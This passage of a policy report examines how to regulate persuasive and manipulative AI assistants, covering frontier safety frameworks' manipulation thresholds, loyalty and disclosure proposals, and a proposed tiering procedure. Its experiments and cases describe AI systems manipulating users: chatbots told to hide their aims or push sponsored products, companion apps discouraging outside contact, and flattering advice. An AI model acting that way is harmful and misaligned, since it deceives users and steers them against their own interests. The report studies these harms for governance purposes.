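That distinction worked against Catherine Waller-Edwards in three courts. She was emotionally vulnerable when her partner persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 they remortgaged it together for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of this would pay off his car loan and credit card. The three courts treated the loan as joint, so the bank hadn't needed to take the extra steps. She won in the UK Supreme Court in 2025. *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* held that a bank must take the steps whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's non-commercial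 loan pays off one partner's debts.

The UK Supreme Court preferred a firm rule to judging each loan individually because a bank can apply the rule just by reading the application, and the steps it requires are simple and inexpensive. The FCA took the opposite approach with targeted support, adding a middle category because the line between information and advice had been too sharp. The cost of the duties probably explains much of the difference. A broad rule does little harm when it requires a cheap check, but it can leave people without help when it requires a full assessment of their finances.

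### The criteria that recur

Six criteria appear repeatedly in these rules, though no field relies on all of them equally.

| Criterion | Finance | Medical software | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Central | Allowed if a professional can check the result | Part of the relationship |
| A specific recommended act | A deal in a particular investment | A diagnosis or treatment | A gift, loan or other transaction |
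| Stakes | No minimum sum in the EU's five tests | Stricter for urgent decisions | The transaction must call for an explanation |
| Trust or dependence | Whether the advice appears suitable for the person | Risk of relying too much on software | Central |
| Conflict of interest | Disclosure duties for public recommendations in the EU | Not one of the four conditions | Abuse of trust for one's own benefit |
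| Chance to check the reasons | Doesn't stop a recommendation from being advice | Central | Independent advice counts but may not be enough |

Personalisation is the test that works least well for chatbots, because almost every answer responds to one person's message. A rule that treated any tailoring as advice would cover an explanation of compound interest that used a student's pocket money as an example. The EU test is narrower, since it also requires a recommendation about a particular investment. But people readily tell chatbots their age, income and worries, so many answers about money will take their circumstances into account.

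Requiring **a specific recommended act** would exclude most teaching, but it would also exclude influence that stops at a belief. A chatbot could convince a parent that a vaccine is dangerous without ever telling them to refuse it. Recommendations can also build up over a long conversation. In a simple case of this, ESMA treats a neutral alert that a share has reached a certain price as part of an earlier recommendation to sell at that price. With a chatbot, an investigator might have to read months of messages to find the connection.

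AI assistants often lack information about the stakes. A bank can see the size of a loan and whose debts it will pay, but a chatbot asked about a fund may not have been told whether the user plans to invest €50 or their life savings. Courts have a further advantage because they judge a transaction after it has happened.

The law can presume that patients trust their doctors, but users of the same AI assistant differ in how much they trust it. One person may use it to check spelling while another consults it about every decision. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. A rule that presumed trust in every case would therefore be wrong about many users, while requiring proof of trust would mean gathering evidence about each user.

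A **conflict of interest** is easier to establish when a company earns commission or has told its assistant to favour a product. The criterion misses harm that benefits nobody in particular, such as the one-sided relationship advice described earlier. It can also be too broad, because almost every company gains something when people keep using its assistant.

Chatbots appear to offer **the chance to check the reasons**, since they can explain any answer and often link to sources. But in its test, the FDA assumes a trained professional with enough time, who should also learn how the developer tested the software, on which patients, and what information is missing. A chatbot's explanation of why a drug suits someone rarely includes any of this, and a patient may not know to ask. Checking the reasons also wouldn't reveal what the chatbot had left out, as in the earlier example of the investment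 fund.

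## Thresholds that apply to a whole model

The rules for finance, medicine and undue influence apply to one recommendation, program or transaction at a time. An AI developer can't assess each use before release because it doesn't yet know who will use the model or for what, and other companies may build products on it that the developer never sees. Some developers therefore rate the model itself. They test how well it can manipulate people when instructed to, and promise extra safeguards if it does this too well.

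This approach can cover cases that a test of intended purpose misses, such as an assistant with secretly slanted political answers, because testers can measure how persuasive a model is regardless of the purpose the company declares. It also works when there is no product to examine, such as when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The thief may be able to remove the model's safeguards and ignore the terms of service.

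### Google DeepMind's threshold, phrase by phrase

Google DeepMind introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and kept the same wording in version 3.1 (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during its conversations with people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

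Google DeepMind defines few of these words, so most of the readings below are simply the natural ones.

| Words | What they seem to require |
|---|---|
| "systematically" | An effect that someone could repeat across many users, rather than one person talked into something |
| "substantially" | A large change, though the framework gives no minimum |
| "beliefs and behavior" | A change in both, so a shift on a rating scale isn't enough |
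| "identified high stakes contexts" | Subjects that the company has picked out as dangerous |
| "additional" | More harm than there would be without generative AI |
| "expected harm" | Harm weighted by how likely it is, so nobody has to wait for victims |
| "severe scale" | Harm on a large scale, again with no figure |

The reading of "additional" does come from Google DeepMind, which explains in a footnote that the baseline for its misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI. The difference from that baseline is a kind of excess shift, measured in harm instead of belief. Unlike a baseline of today's web search, this one doesn't change as search engines add AI.

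In a hypothetical case, fraudsters use a model to talk to a million savers. A fixed script would have persuaded 1% of them to hand over €2,000 each, and the model persuades 1.5%. That is 5,000 more victims and €10 million more in losses. The odds ratio is about 1.5, close to the figure for strengthened beliefs when Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues on public policy in the DeepMind experiment. But 99.5% of the savers behave as they would have with the script. It's unclear whether the model changed behaviour "substantially" or whether €10 million in extra losses is "severe", because neither term is defined.

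Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower type of threshold, called a tracked capability level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated 2026) describes these levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google DeepMind set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. The framework therefore has no level for a model that could cause significant but not severe harm by manipulating people. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially as research develops.

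### Testing Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold before releasing that model. The main test was similar to the later experiment with 10,101 people but smaller, with 610 participants recruited in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, which was allowed but not required to use a set of manipulative tactics. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and asked whether participants would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

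Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but it didn't do significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were far below the "alert threshold", which is set slightly below the manipulation threshold to give early warning. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold or any of the framework's other critical levels, and judged it acceptable to release.

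A second test counted manipulative tactics in transcripts, including conversations with a simulated user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to manipulate and when told only to help the user decide. Google DeepMind didn't count this against the model. Its threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing a model, so the company relied mainly on the test with people. Its framework also covers only the harm that follows from manipulation, such as losing money, and not the harm to a person's autonomy. A model could therefore become steadily more manipulative and stay below the threshold, as long as it didn't get better results.

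External testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This is useful evidence about misuse, but it is weak evidence about persuasion that looks harmless, such as a selection of true facts.

The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than its predecessor doesn't rule out a real difference between them. Even with 421 people talking to each model, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance if about half of each group changed their minds. The report also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came to it. And petitions and small donations are far from harm "at severe scale". An experiment can't ethically produce severe harm, so somebody has to judge whether the effects it did produce would amount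 to harm on that scale.

Google DeepMind still tests new models this way. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation, with sections on threat models and independent external testing.

### What happens when a model reaches the threshold

Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the threshold, but it would first have to develop safeguards against misuse, such as further safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts or checks on users' identity. It would then test the safeguards and write a safety case, an argument, open to assessment by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to accept that argument before the company released the model to the public.

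Version 3.1 also recommends "security level 2+" for the model's weights, up from level 2 in 2025. The extra measures are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing or altering the model. Google DeepMind recommends stricter levels for models that could automate AI research. It argues that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so security that seriously slowed innovation wouldn't be justified.

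When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may consider what rival models can do. If a competitor's public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, each can cite the others' models to justify its own, and highly manipulative models could become common without any one release having added much risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

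### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI was the first to set a threshold for persuasion. The initial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. A medium rating meant that a model's content was about as persuasive as what people typically write. A high rating meant that a model could have as much influence as someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and a critical rating meant that it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI found that GPT-4o narrowly reached the medium rating for persuasion.

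These ratings had stronger consequences than Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI could release a model only if its persuasion rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The revised version covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

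There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's position, because a company can restrict uses such as campaigns and fraud without deciding how persuasive a model is allowed to be. Later evidence also partly supports it, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months.

The main objection is that rules on use don't require anyone to measure how persuasive a model is before release. A developer might learn that a new model was much more persuasive only by catching people misusing it, and covert persuasion is hard to catch. The requirement for sudden or irreversible harm is also questionable, because an election result stands even if opinions later drift back. And a definition of severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars doesn't obviously cover a manipulated vote, however many people were manipulated.

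OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to agree that manipulation usually works slowly. Google DeepMind treats this as a reason for lighter security but keeps testing for manipulation, whereas OpenAI treated it as one reason to stop rating persuasion. They disagree more about whether slow, scattered harm belongs in a framework built for catastrophes than about how persuasive models are.

### Manipulation in the EU's code of practice

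OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of human control.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the code's definition of harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and is aimed either at very many people or at the few who make especially important decisions. The code emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

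Because the code joins beliefs and behaviour with "or", a distorted belief is enough to meet its definition, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, and Article 5 of the AI Act requires a harmful decision. The code therefore relies almost entirely on the word "distortion" to separate manipulation from teaching, especially as its definition lists persuasion among the means. A lesson on coin tosses given to a million students deliberately changes the beliefs of a large population, and it falls outside the definition only because it makes those beliefs more accurate.

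METR's template sets out what a signatory would do about each of the four risks:

- define risk tiers by what models can do, in measurable terms, including at least one tier that its current models haven't reached
- describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models might get there
- carry out a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and repeat it at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions
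- give independent evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed
- go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable

The code doesn't supply the tiers, and they are hard to define for manipulation. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a tier that begins when a model succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it refers to attacks that could kill more than 100 people. In the August 2025 draft, the manipulation tier is only an ellipsis and a note that somebody should define a measurable one.

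METR did list safeguards for the tier it couldn't define. A developer would avoid training or prompting its model to influence users' opinions surreptitiously, publish the model's instructions, and work with companies, such as social media platforms, that use the model to reach large audiences. Most of these measures concern how people use a model or what its developer tells it to do, so they would make sense for a model of any ability. This suggests that the missing numerical threshold may matter less than it first appears.

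### Yellow and red lines, and companies without a line

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has an early-warning line below its main one, as Google DeepMind does. Crossing the lower, yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, while crossing the main, red line means suspending development or release. In July 2025, the laboratory reported tests of recent models from several developers. None crossed a red line in any area, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people.

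In its 2026 update, the laboratory tested newer models by having them try to persuade other language models. This is much cheaper than recruiting people and allows many more trials. But a language model may be persuaded for reasons that wouldn't persuade a person, so the results are better for comparing models than for estimating how much they would persuade the public.

If most models have crossed a yellow line, a regulator can't use it to decide which of them to worry about. The line may still be in the right place, because most models may be persuasive enough to need stronger safeguards. If they are, a test that spread them evenly across the categories would be misleading.

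Anthropic's October 2024 policy had no threshold for persuasion, and neither did the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in early 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. All four documents predate the EU code. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have since signed it, so they now need a manipulation tier of some kind, while Meta refused to sign.

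A company can also test for manipulation without committing to a limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a "dual-use" capability, alongside CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. The term is fair, since it is hard to separate the ability that helps a fraudster from the one that helps a teacher.

### Would a threshold catch every strong model?

That overlap is the most serious problem with rating a model's ability. In the experiments described earlier, models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of relevant information quickly. A developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at explaining a diagnosis or teaching physics. As models improve, their scores on a persuasion test will probably rise with their knowledge and fluency, until every strong model passes any fixed threshold.

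Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both more persuasive than a set of flashcards, but neither reached Google DeepMind's threshold, which also requires severe harm in high-stakes contexts. Whether a model meets that requirement depends partly on who would misuse it, how many people they could reach and what those people would lose. Google DeepMind says its method, which used to focus mainly on capability in isolation, now assesses real-world harm more directly.

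Such judgements can change a threshold considerably. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind then revised its framework, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro was assessed as below that level. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a reader who compared only the two results might think the newer model was less capable.

The usual reply is that it wouldn't matter much if a threshold caught every strong model, because reaching it triggers safeguards and doesn't ban advice. The strength of this reply depends on the framework. It works for Google DeepMind's, under which a model that reached the threshold could still teach and advise once the company had dealt with the misuse. It wouldn't have worked as well for OpenAI's 2023 framework, which barred the release of any model still rated high for persuasion after safeguards. Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's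 system, the reply works only for models that reach the yellow line but not the red one.

Whether a capability threshold is justified also depends on the safeguards it triggers. Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't affect a student asking about a coin toss, and neither does investigating accounts that run thousands of near-identical political conversations. But training the model to refuse one-sided arguments would also turn away a student preparing for a debate. Checking every user's identity would deter some people who ask about debt or medication because they have nobody else to ask. When a threshold covers nearly every strong model, these restrictions affect nearly every user. The case for a capability threshold is therefore much stronger when it imposes duties on the developer than when it restricts what the model may discuss.

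A threshold for strong models can also miss weak ones, because a campaign could get strong results from a small, non-frontier model by giving it persuasion training like that in the 2025 experiments. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro by instructing it to manipulate, which is a less thorough way to bring out that ability than training. In its discussion of AI research, the company warns that outsiders may work harder to bring out a model's abilities than the people assessing its risks. A determined group might therefore get stronger manipulation than the testers did from a model that scored below the threshold.

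Finally, Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone outside the company uses the model to cause harm. No outsider was using the model that way when it gave the flattering relationship advice in Anthropic's transcripts, and no outsider would be to blame if a developer quietly told its own assistant to favour a sponsor. Both could happen with a model far below the threshold, since agreeing with an upset user takes very little skill.

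## A procedure for sorting uses into tiers

A single threshold for a whole model can't separate a tutor from a campaign's chatbot, so someone has to sort individual uses. Researchers and legislators have suggested ranking methods of persuasion, requiring assistants to be loyal to their users, making assistants disclose their aims, and limiting how far they can tailor persuasion to one person.

### Ranking the methods of persuasion

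El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the result of persuasion, such as a bad investment, from harm in the method, such as weakening someone's ability to decide. They concentrate on the method and rank six groups of techniques by how likely they are to cause that kind of harm:

- **Higher risk:** deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as threats, scapegoating and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality)
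- **Intermediate risk:** seeming human; building trust and rapport; changing how people see their choices
- **Lower risk:** personalisation

The main argument for this approach is that people disagree less about whether gaslighting is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. An assistant that persuades users to count calories may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. Before release, a developer can't know which of them will use it, but can test whether it gaslights people.

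El-Sayed and colleagues also expect manipulative methods to cause many harmful outcomes, because people whose reasoning is impaired make worse choices. But in later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a larger number of manipulative cues didn't reliably change more minds.

The ranking also leaves out the stakes. Omitting relevant facts is in the intermediate group, so a lie about the battery life of headphones would rank above a one-sided account of a heart operation. El-Sayed and colleagues say that their ordering is "not an exact science" and meant it only for deciding which safeguards to develop first. It is not suited to a regulator's task of sorting whole products.

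### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests before their own. *AI loyalty* (2020) proposed assistants that do the same and suggested that loyalty could be a selling point. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would put the duty on companies whose assistants behave like personal advisers. For example, if payday lenders had funded a platform, its assistant would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans.

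Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer takes on the duty by designing an assistant that appears to act for users and invites them to rely on it. The assistant's purpose, how much users tell it and how long they use it all matter.

The great advantage of a loyalty duty is that nobody has to prove harm. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which the trustee also profits. The trustee has broken the duty even if the venture succeeds. On this view, an assistant with a secret sponsor wrongs its users even when the sponsor's product is good.

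Lange wants developers to eliminate such conflicts where possible. Otherwise, they should keep the conflict from affecting decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If that fails, they should stop the activity.

However, the duty could cover almost everything. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone had used it for months, set custom instructions and shared personal details. Lange also says commercial developers often optimise for engagement itself, which they cannot easily separate from the quality of the advice using current methods. Taken literally, the duty might require many companies to stop training their assistants as they do now.

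Detecting slow harm to users would also mean watching them more closely, which Lange acknowledges is a form of power over them. Lange cites Khan and Pozen's objections to similar proposals for online platforms: the conflict of interest is built into the business, enforcement is hard at that scale, and calling companies fiduciaries may displace stronger rules.

Another worry is that a loyal assistant might become bossy. Erickson replies that it could warn a user about vaping and still answer questions about vapes. That seems right for vaping, but loyalty is less helpful in politics, where people disagree about what is in a voter's interest.

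North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 shows what such a duty might look like in law. According to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624*, the bill would prohibit platforms from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests, and it has separate duties on influence, emotional dependence and personalised content. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as too sweeping and recommends narrower rules such as Utah's, which require licensed professionals to oversee mental health chatbots and companies to test them regularly.

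### Disclosing the aim

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

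Opinions moved 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

Disclosing the aim therefore looks much more useful than disclosing that the speaker is a machine, but it doesn't always work. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

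| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, without labels and told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

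The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning together, but the difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one.

There are several possible reasons why disclosure had less effect here. "Sponsored" is a familiar word and less alarming than an order to conceal a goal. People may also care less about being steered towards a novel than towards a policy. And many apparently didn't connect the labels with bias in the chatbot's advice.

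For shopping, changing the advice may work better than adding a notice. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate of such recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. The tests didn't measure what people bought. Still, a regulator could require shops to build in that step, so customers wouldn't have to know to ask for it.

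Mandatory disclosure has drawbacks too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notices. They point out that a company can lie in the notices, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. People who saw the instructions also disapproved more of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for it. People might react the same way to a public health campaign that was honest about its aims.

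### Limits on personalised persuasion

EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would stop companies from using people's chats to target advertisements at them, and would limit the use of chats to build profiles. The case for such limits is that people tell chatbots things they would never tell an advertiser. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as low risk in itself, but warn that it can make other techniques more effective. For example, fearmongering may work better on someone the assistant knows is anxious.

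The evidence on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed. The large British experiments found only a small effect, but Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

A general ban on tailored persuasion would also prevent some of its best uses. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Having an AI address each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than telling them it was wrong. The effects of tailoring the conversation to their values and tailoring the information did not differ significantly. The tailored conversations probably also contained far more information than the simple correction, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from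 tailoring. But it is hard to see how anyone could correct a mistaken belief without responding to what the person believes.

A better limit would distinguish between answering what someone has just said and searching a stored profile for their weak points. New York has moved in this direction for children. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a law signed in October restricts 12 categories of companion features for under-18s, including the use of something a child confided the day before.

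Brinsa adds that the law can cover general-purpose assistants and that every user gets the child's version until proven to be an adult. That could affect a great deal of ordinary advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) similarly notes that small changes in a chatbot bill's definitions can greatly change which products it covers.

### Why one test isn't enough

The simplest alternative to all these proposals is to measure how far an assistant moves beliefs and set a limit. Suppose a probability tutor moves students' estimates by 30 points on a 100-point scale, and a campaign's chatbot moves voters' ratings by 10. No limit could cover the chatbot and exempt the tutor, because the tutor moves beliefs further.

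Subtracting the baseline influence doesn't help. If an ordinary lesson would have moved the students 12 points and a leaflet would have moved the voters 6, the excess shifts are 18 points for the students and 4 for the voters, so the tutor still scores higher.

Multiplying the shift in belief by the number of people affected does not reliably rank the campaign chatbot above the tutor. With 1,000 students and 100,000 voters, the tutor scores 18,000 and the chatbot 400,000, but a tutor with a million students would score 18 million. Counting only shifts away from the truth would keep the tutor out of the high-risk tier, but it would also keep out a campaign chatbot that said nothing false.

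Some evaluators judge models by how much they shift opinions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory update described earlier, counts a significant change of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. It reports success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% for six models. A model that changed minds with good evidence could score as highly as one that used tricks.

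Declared purpose and conduct have their own blind spots. The next table applies three simple rules to six uses, again with invented shifts.

| Use | Shift | Moves beliefs 10 points or more? | Declared purpose is to persuade? | Transcript shows manipulative tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tutor | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Honest, open campaign chatbot | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health agency's open debunking bot | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
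| Companion app that discourages outside contact | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Shop assistant with a hidden commission and a calm manner | 8 | No | No | No |
| General assistant with a secret political slant, using only true facts | 4 | No | No | No |

A rule based on purpose treats the health agency like the campaign and misses the companion app. A rule based on conduct covers the companion app but misses both assistants with secret aims, because their replies look like ordinary good advice. A regulator who counted a use as high risk if it failed any of the three rules would still include the tutor and miss those two assistants.

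### Seven questions

This procedure combines the proposals above with criteria that recur in finance, medicine and law. The combination is this report's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The procedure sorts uses into tiers. A use is a particular assistant, with its instructions, doing a particular kind of task, so one assistant can have uses in several tiers. The numerical cut-offs are starting points.

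1. **Who chose the direction of change?** A useful check is whether the assistant would argue the opposite if the facts were reversed. Given a coin that landed tails 60% of the time, an honest tutor would teach 60%, so the evidence sets the direction. A campaign's chatbot would back the same candidate whatever the facts. Sometimes the user chooses, as when a student asks for the best case for one side of a debate. A company has also chosen if it knows that its assistant pushes people a certain way and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Lange draws a similar line between an imperfect measure of users' satisfaction and a known fault that a developer keeps for profit.

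2. **Do users know?** A notice counts only if at least half of users can say afterwards who chose the aim and what it was. Telling them that they are talking to an AI isn't enough.

3. **Who gains?** The important case is one where whoever chose the direction would gain even if the user ended up worse off. A shop earns its commission on a bad pair of headphones. A tutor's publisher also earns money, but not by making students worse at probability.

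4. **What are the stakes, and can the user undo the decision?** Stakes are serious if they involve someone's health, home, legal rights, close relationships or vote, or more than a month's income. They are also serious if the person can't reverse an important decision within a few weeks.

5. **Is the user dependent or vulnerable?** This includes children and people who are ill or in debt. It also includes people who have come to rely heavily on the assistant, whatever their age. Loneliness can count, unlike under the EU's ban.

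6. **How wide and repeated is the reach?** Reach is wide if the influence affects more than 100,000 people a year. Reach matters because small losses can add up.

7. **What is the excess shift, and does it move people towards or away from the truth?** For opinions, the test is of the factual beliefs behind them. The provider needs an experiment if the stakes are serious and the reach is wide. Otherwise a reasoned estimate is enough.

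### Four tiers

| Tier | Duties |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Correct known errors. Run an experiment if the seventh question calls for one. No special notices or limits on subjects. |
| **Declared** | Before trying to persuade users, tell them who chose the aim, what it is and who gains. Keep the assistant's instructions for auditors. If the assistant sells things, show a neutral comparison first. |
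| **High risk** | Meet all the duties for declared uses. Test the assistant on people like its users before release. Have an independent reviewer examine its instructions and a sample of replies. Keep staff who are responsible for sales or engagement out of decisions about what it tells people. |
| **Prohibited** | Stop the influence. The rest of the product can continue in whichever tier fits it. |

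A use starts in the ordinary tier if the evidence or the user sets the direction, and in the declared tier if someone else does. The answers to the other questions then move it up or down.

- **From declared to high risk:** the stakes are serious, or users are dependent or vulnerable, or the aim is hidden and the reach is wide.
- **To prohibited:** the aim is hidden, whoever chose it would gain even if the user lost, and either the stakes are serious or users are dependent or vulnerable.
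- **From high risk back to declared:** the stakes are the only reason for the higher tier, the aim is open, whoever chose it wouldn't gain from users' losses, and tests show that people end up closer to the truth.
- **From ordinary to high risk:** tests on a serious subject show that the assistant leaves people at least 5 points further from the truth than the ordinary alternative would.

The last rule covers unintended harm, such as harm from bad medical information or from flattery that makes a quarrel worse. If the ordinary alternative is misleading, a tester should also compare the assistant with a good source.

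Hiding an aim breaks the rules in every tier above "ordinary". If a small shop conceals a commission on cheap goods, its use stays in the "declared" tier, but the shop must start telling customers about the commission.

### Five cases

In this table the numbers are invented, but several of the cases resemble real products.

| Question | Probability tutor | General assistant asked about a ballot measure | Shop assistant with an undisclosed commission | Companion app that discourages outside contact | Health agency's open debunking bot |
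|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the direction? | The evidence | The evidence | The retailer | The app's maker | The agency |
| Do users know? | No hidden aim | No hidden aim | No | No | Yes |
| Would the chooser gain if users lost? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stakes | Small | Serious, and a vote is final | Small, and customers can return goods | Serious, since friendships are hard to rebuild | Serious |
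| Dependent or vulnerable? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes | Mostly not |
| Reach | 20,000 students, weekly | Millions, a few times each election | 3 million customers a year | 200,000 users, daily | 500,000 people, usually once |
| Excess shift | 18 points towards the truth | 2 points towards the truth on factual questions | 8 points towards a dearer product that is no better | 6 points towards "my friends don't understand me", with no good evidence | 10 points towards the truth |
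| **Tier** | **Ordinary** | **Ordinary** | **High risk** | **Prohibited** | **Declared** |

**The tutor** stays in the ordinary tier even though it has the largest effect, because no one is using it to push a self-serving view on students. If a bug made it teach that a coin is more likely to land tails after five heads, its students would move away from the truth, but its tier wouldn't change because the stakes are small. The publisher would have to fix the bug but wouldn't need an independent reviewer for every lesson. A comparable error in an assistant that explained drug doses would be serious enough to move that assistant to high risk.

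**The general assistant** gives a balanced account of a rent control measure. Because of the stakes and reach, its developer must test whether answers like this leave people better informed, but the assistant doesn't need to add election warnings to every reply. It can also explain how the measure would affect a particular tenant.

Suppose instead that the developer secretly tells the assistant to favour a "yes" vote using only true facts. The use moves from ordinary to prohibited because the developer has chosen the direction, has hidden it, and stands to gain whether or not the voter does, and because nobody can take back a vote after the election. If the developer openly announced the slant, the use would be high risk, like an honest campaign chatbot.

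**The shop assistant** is high risk because the retailer hides the commission from millions of customers, even though each of them loses little. Adding a "Sponsored" label wouldn't change the tier if customers are as confused as the participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A plain sentence about the commission that most customers could later recall would move the assistant down to the declared tier, where the shop would also have to show a neutral comparison first.

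An assistant that recommends headphones for a hidden commission is in the same tier as a campaign chatbot. This may seem excessive, but the retailer can easily leave the tier by disclosing the commission to its customers, so few retailers would have a good reason to stay in it. If the assistant sold loans instead, the hidden commission would be prohibited.

**The companion app** is the easiest case to recognise, but perhaps the hardest to define in law. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user said she wanted to go to a concert against her parents' wishes, and her AI companion told her that they might not understand how precious such emotional fulfilment was to her. Another user mentioned being tired of studying, and his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. One such reply might be harmless, but the app in the table gives them regularly, and its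 maker knows this and keeps the behaviour because it makes users stay longer.

If the user were 40 instead of 16, the tier would stay the same, because the user would still depend on the app. Washington State's new law requires companies to take reasonable measures against replies designed to isolate users from family or friends, and against simulated distress when a user wants to leave. But Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that these duties apply only if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors.

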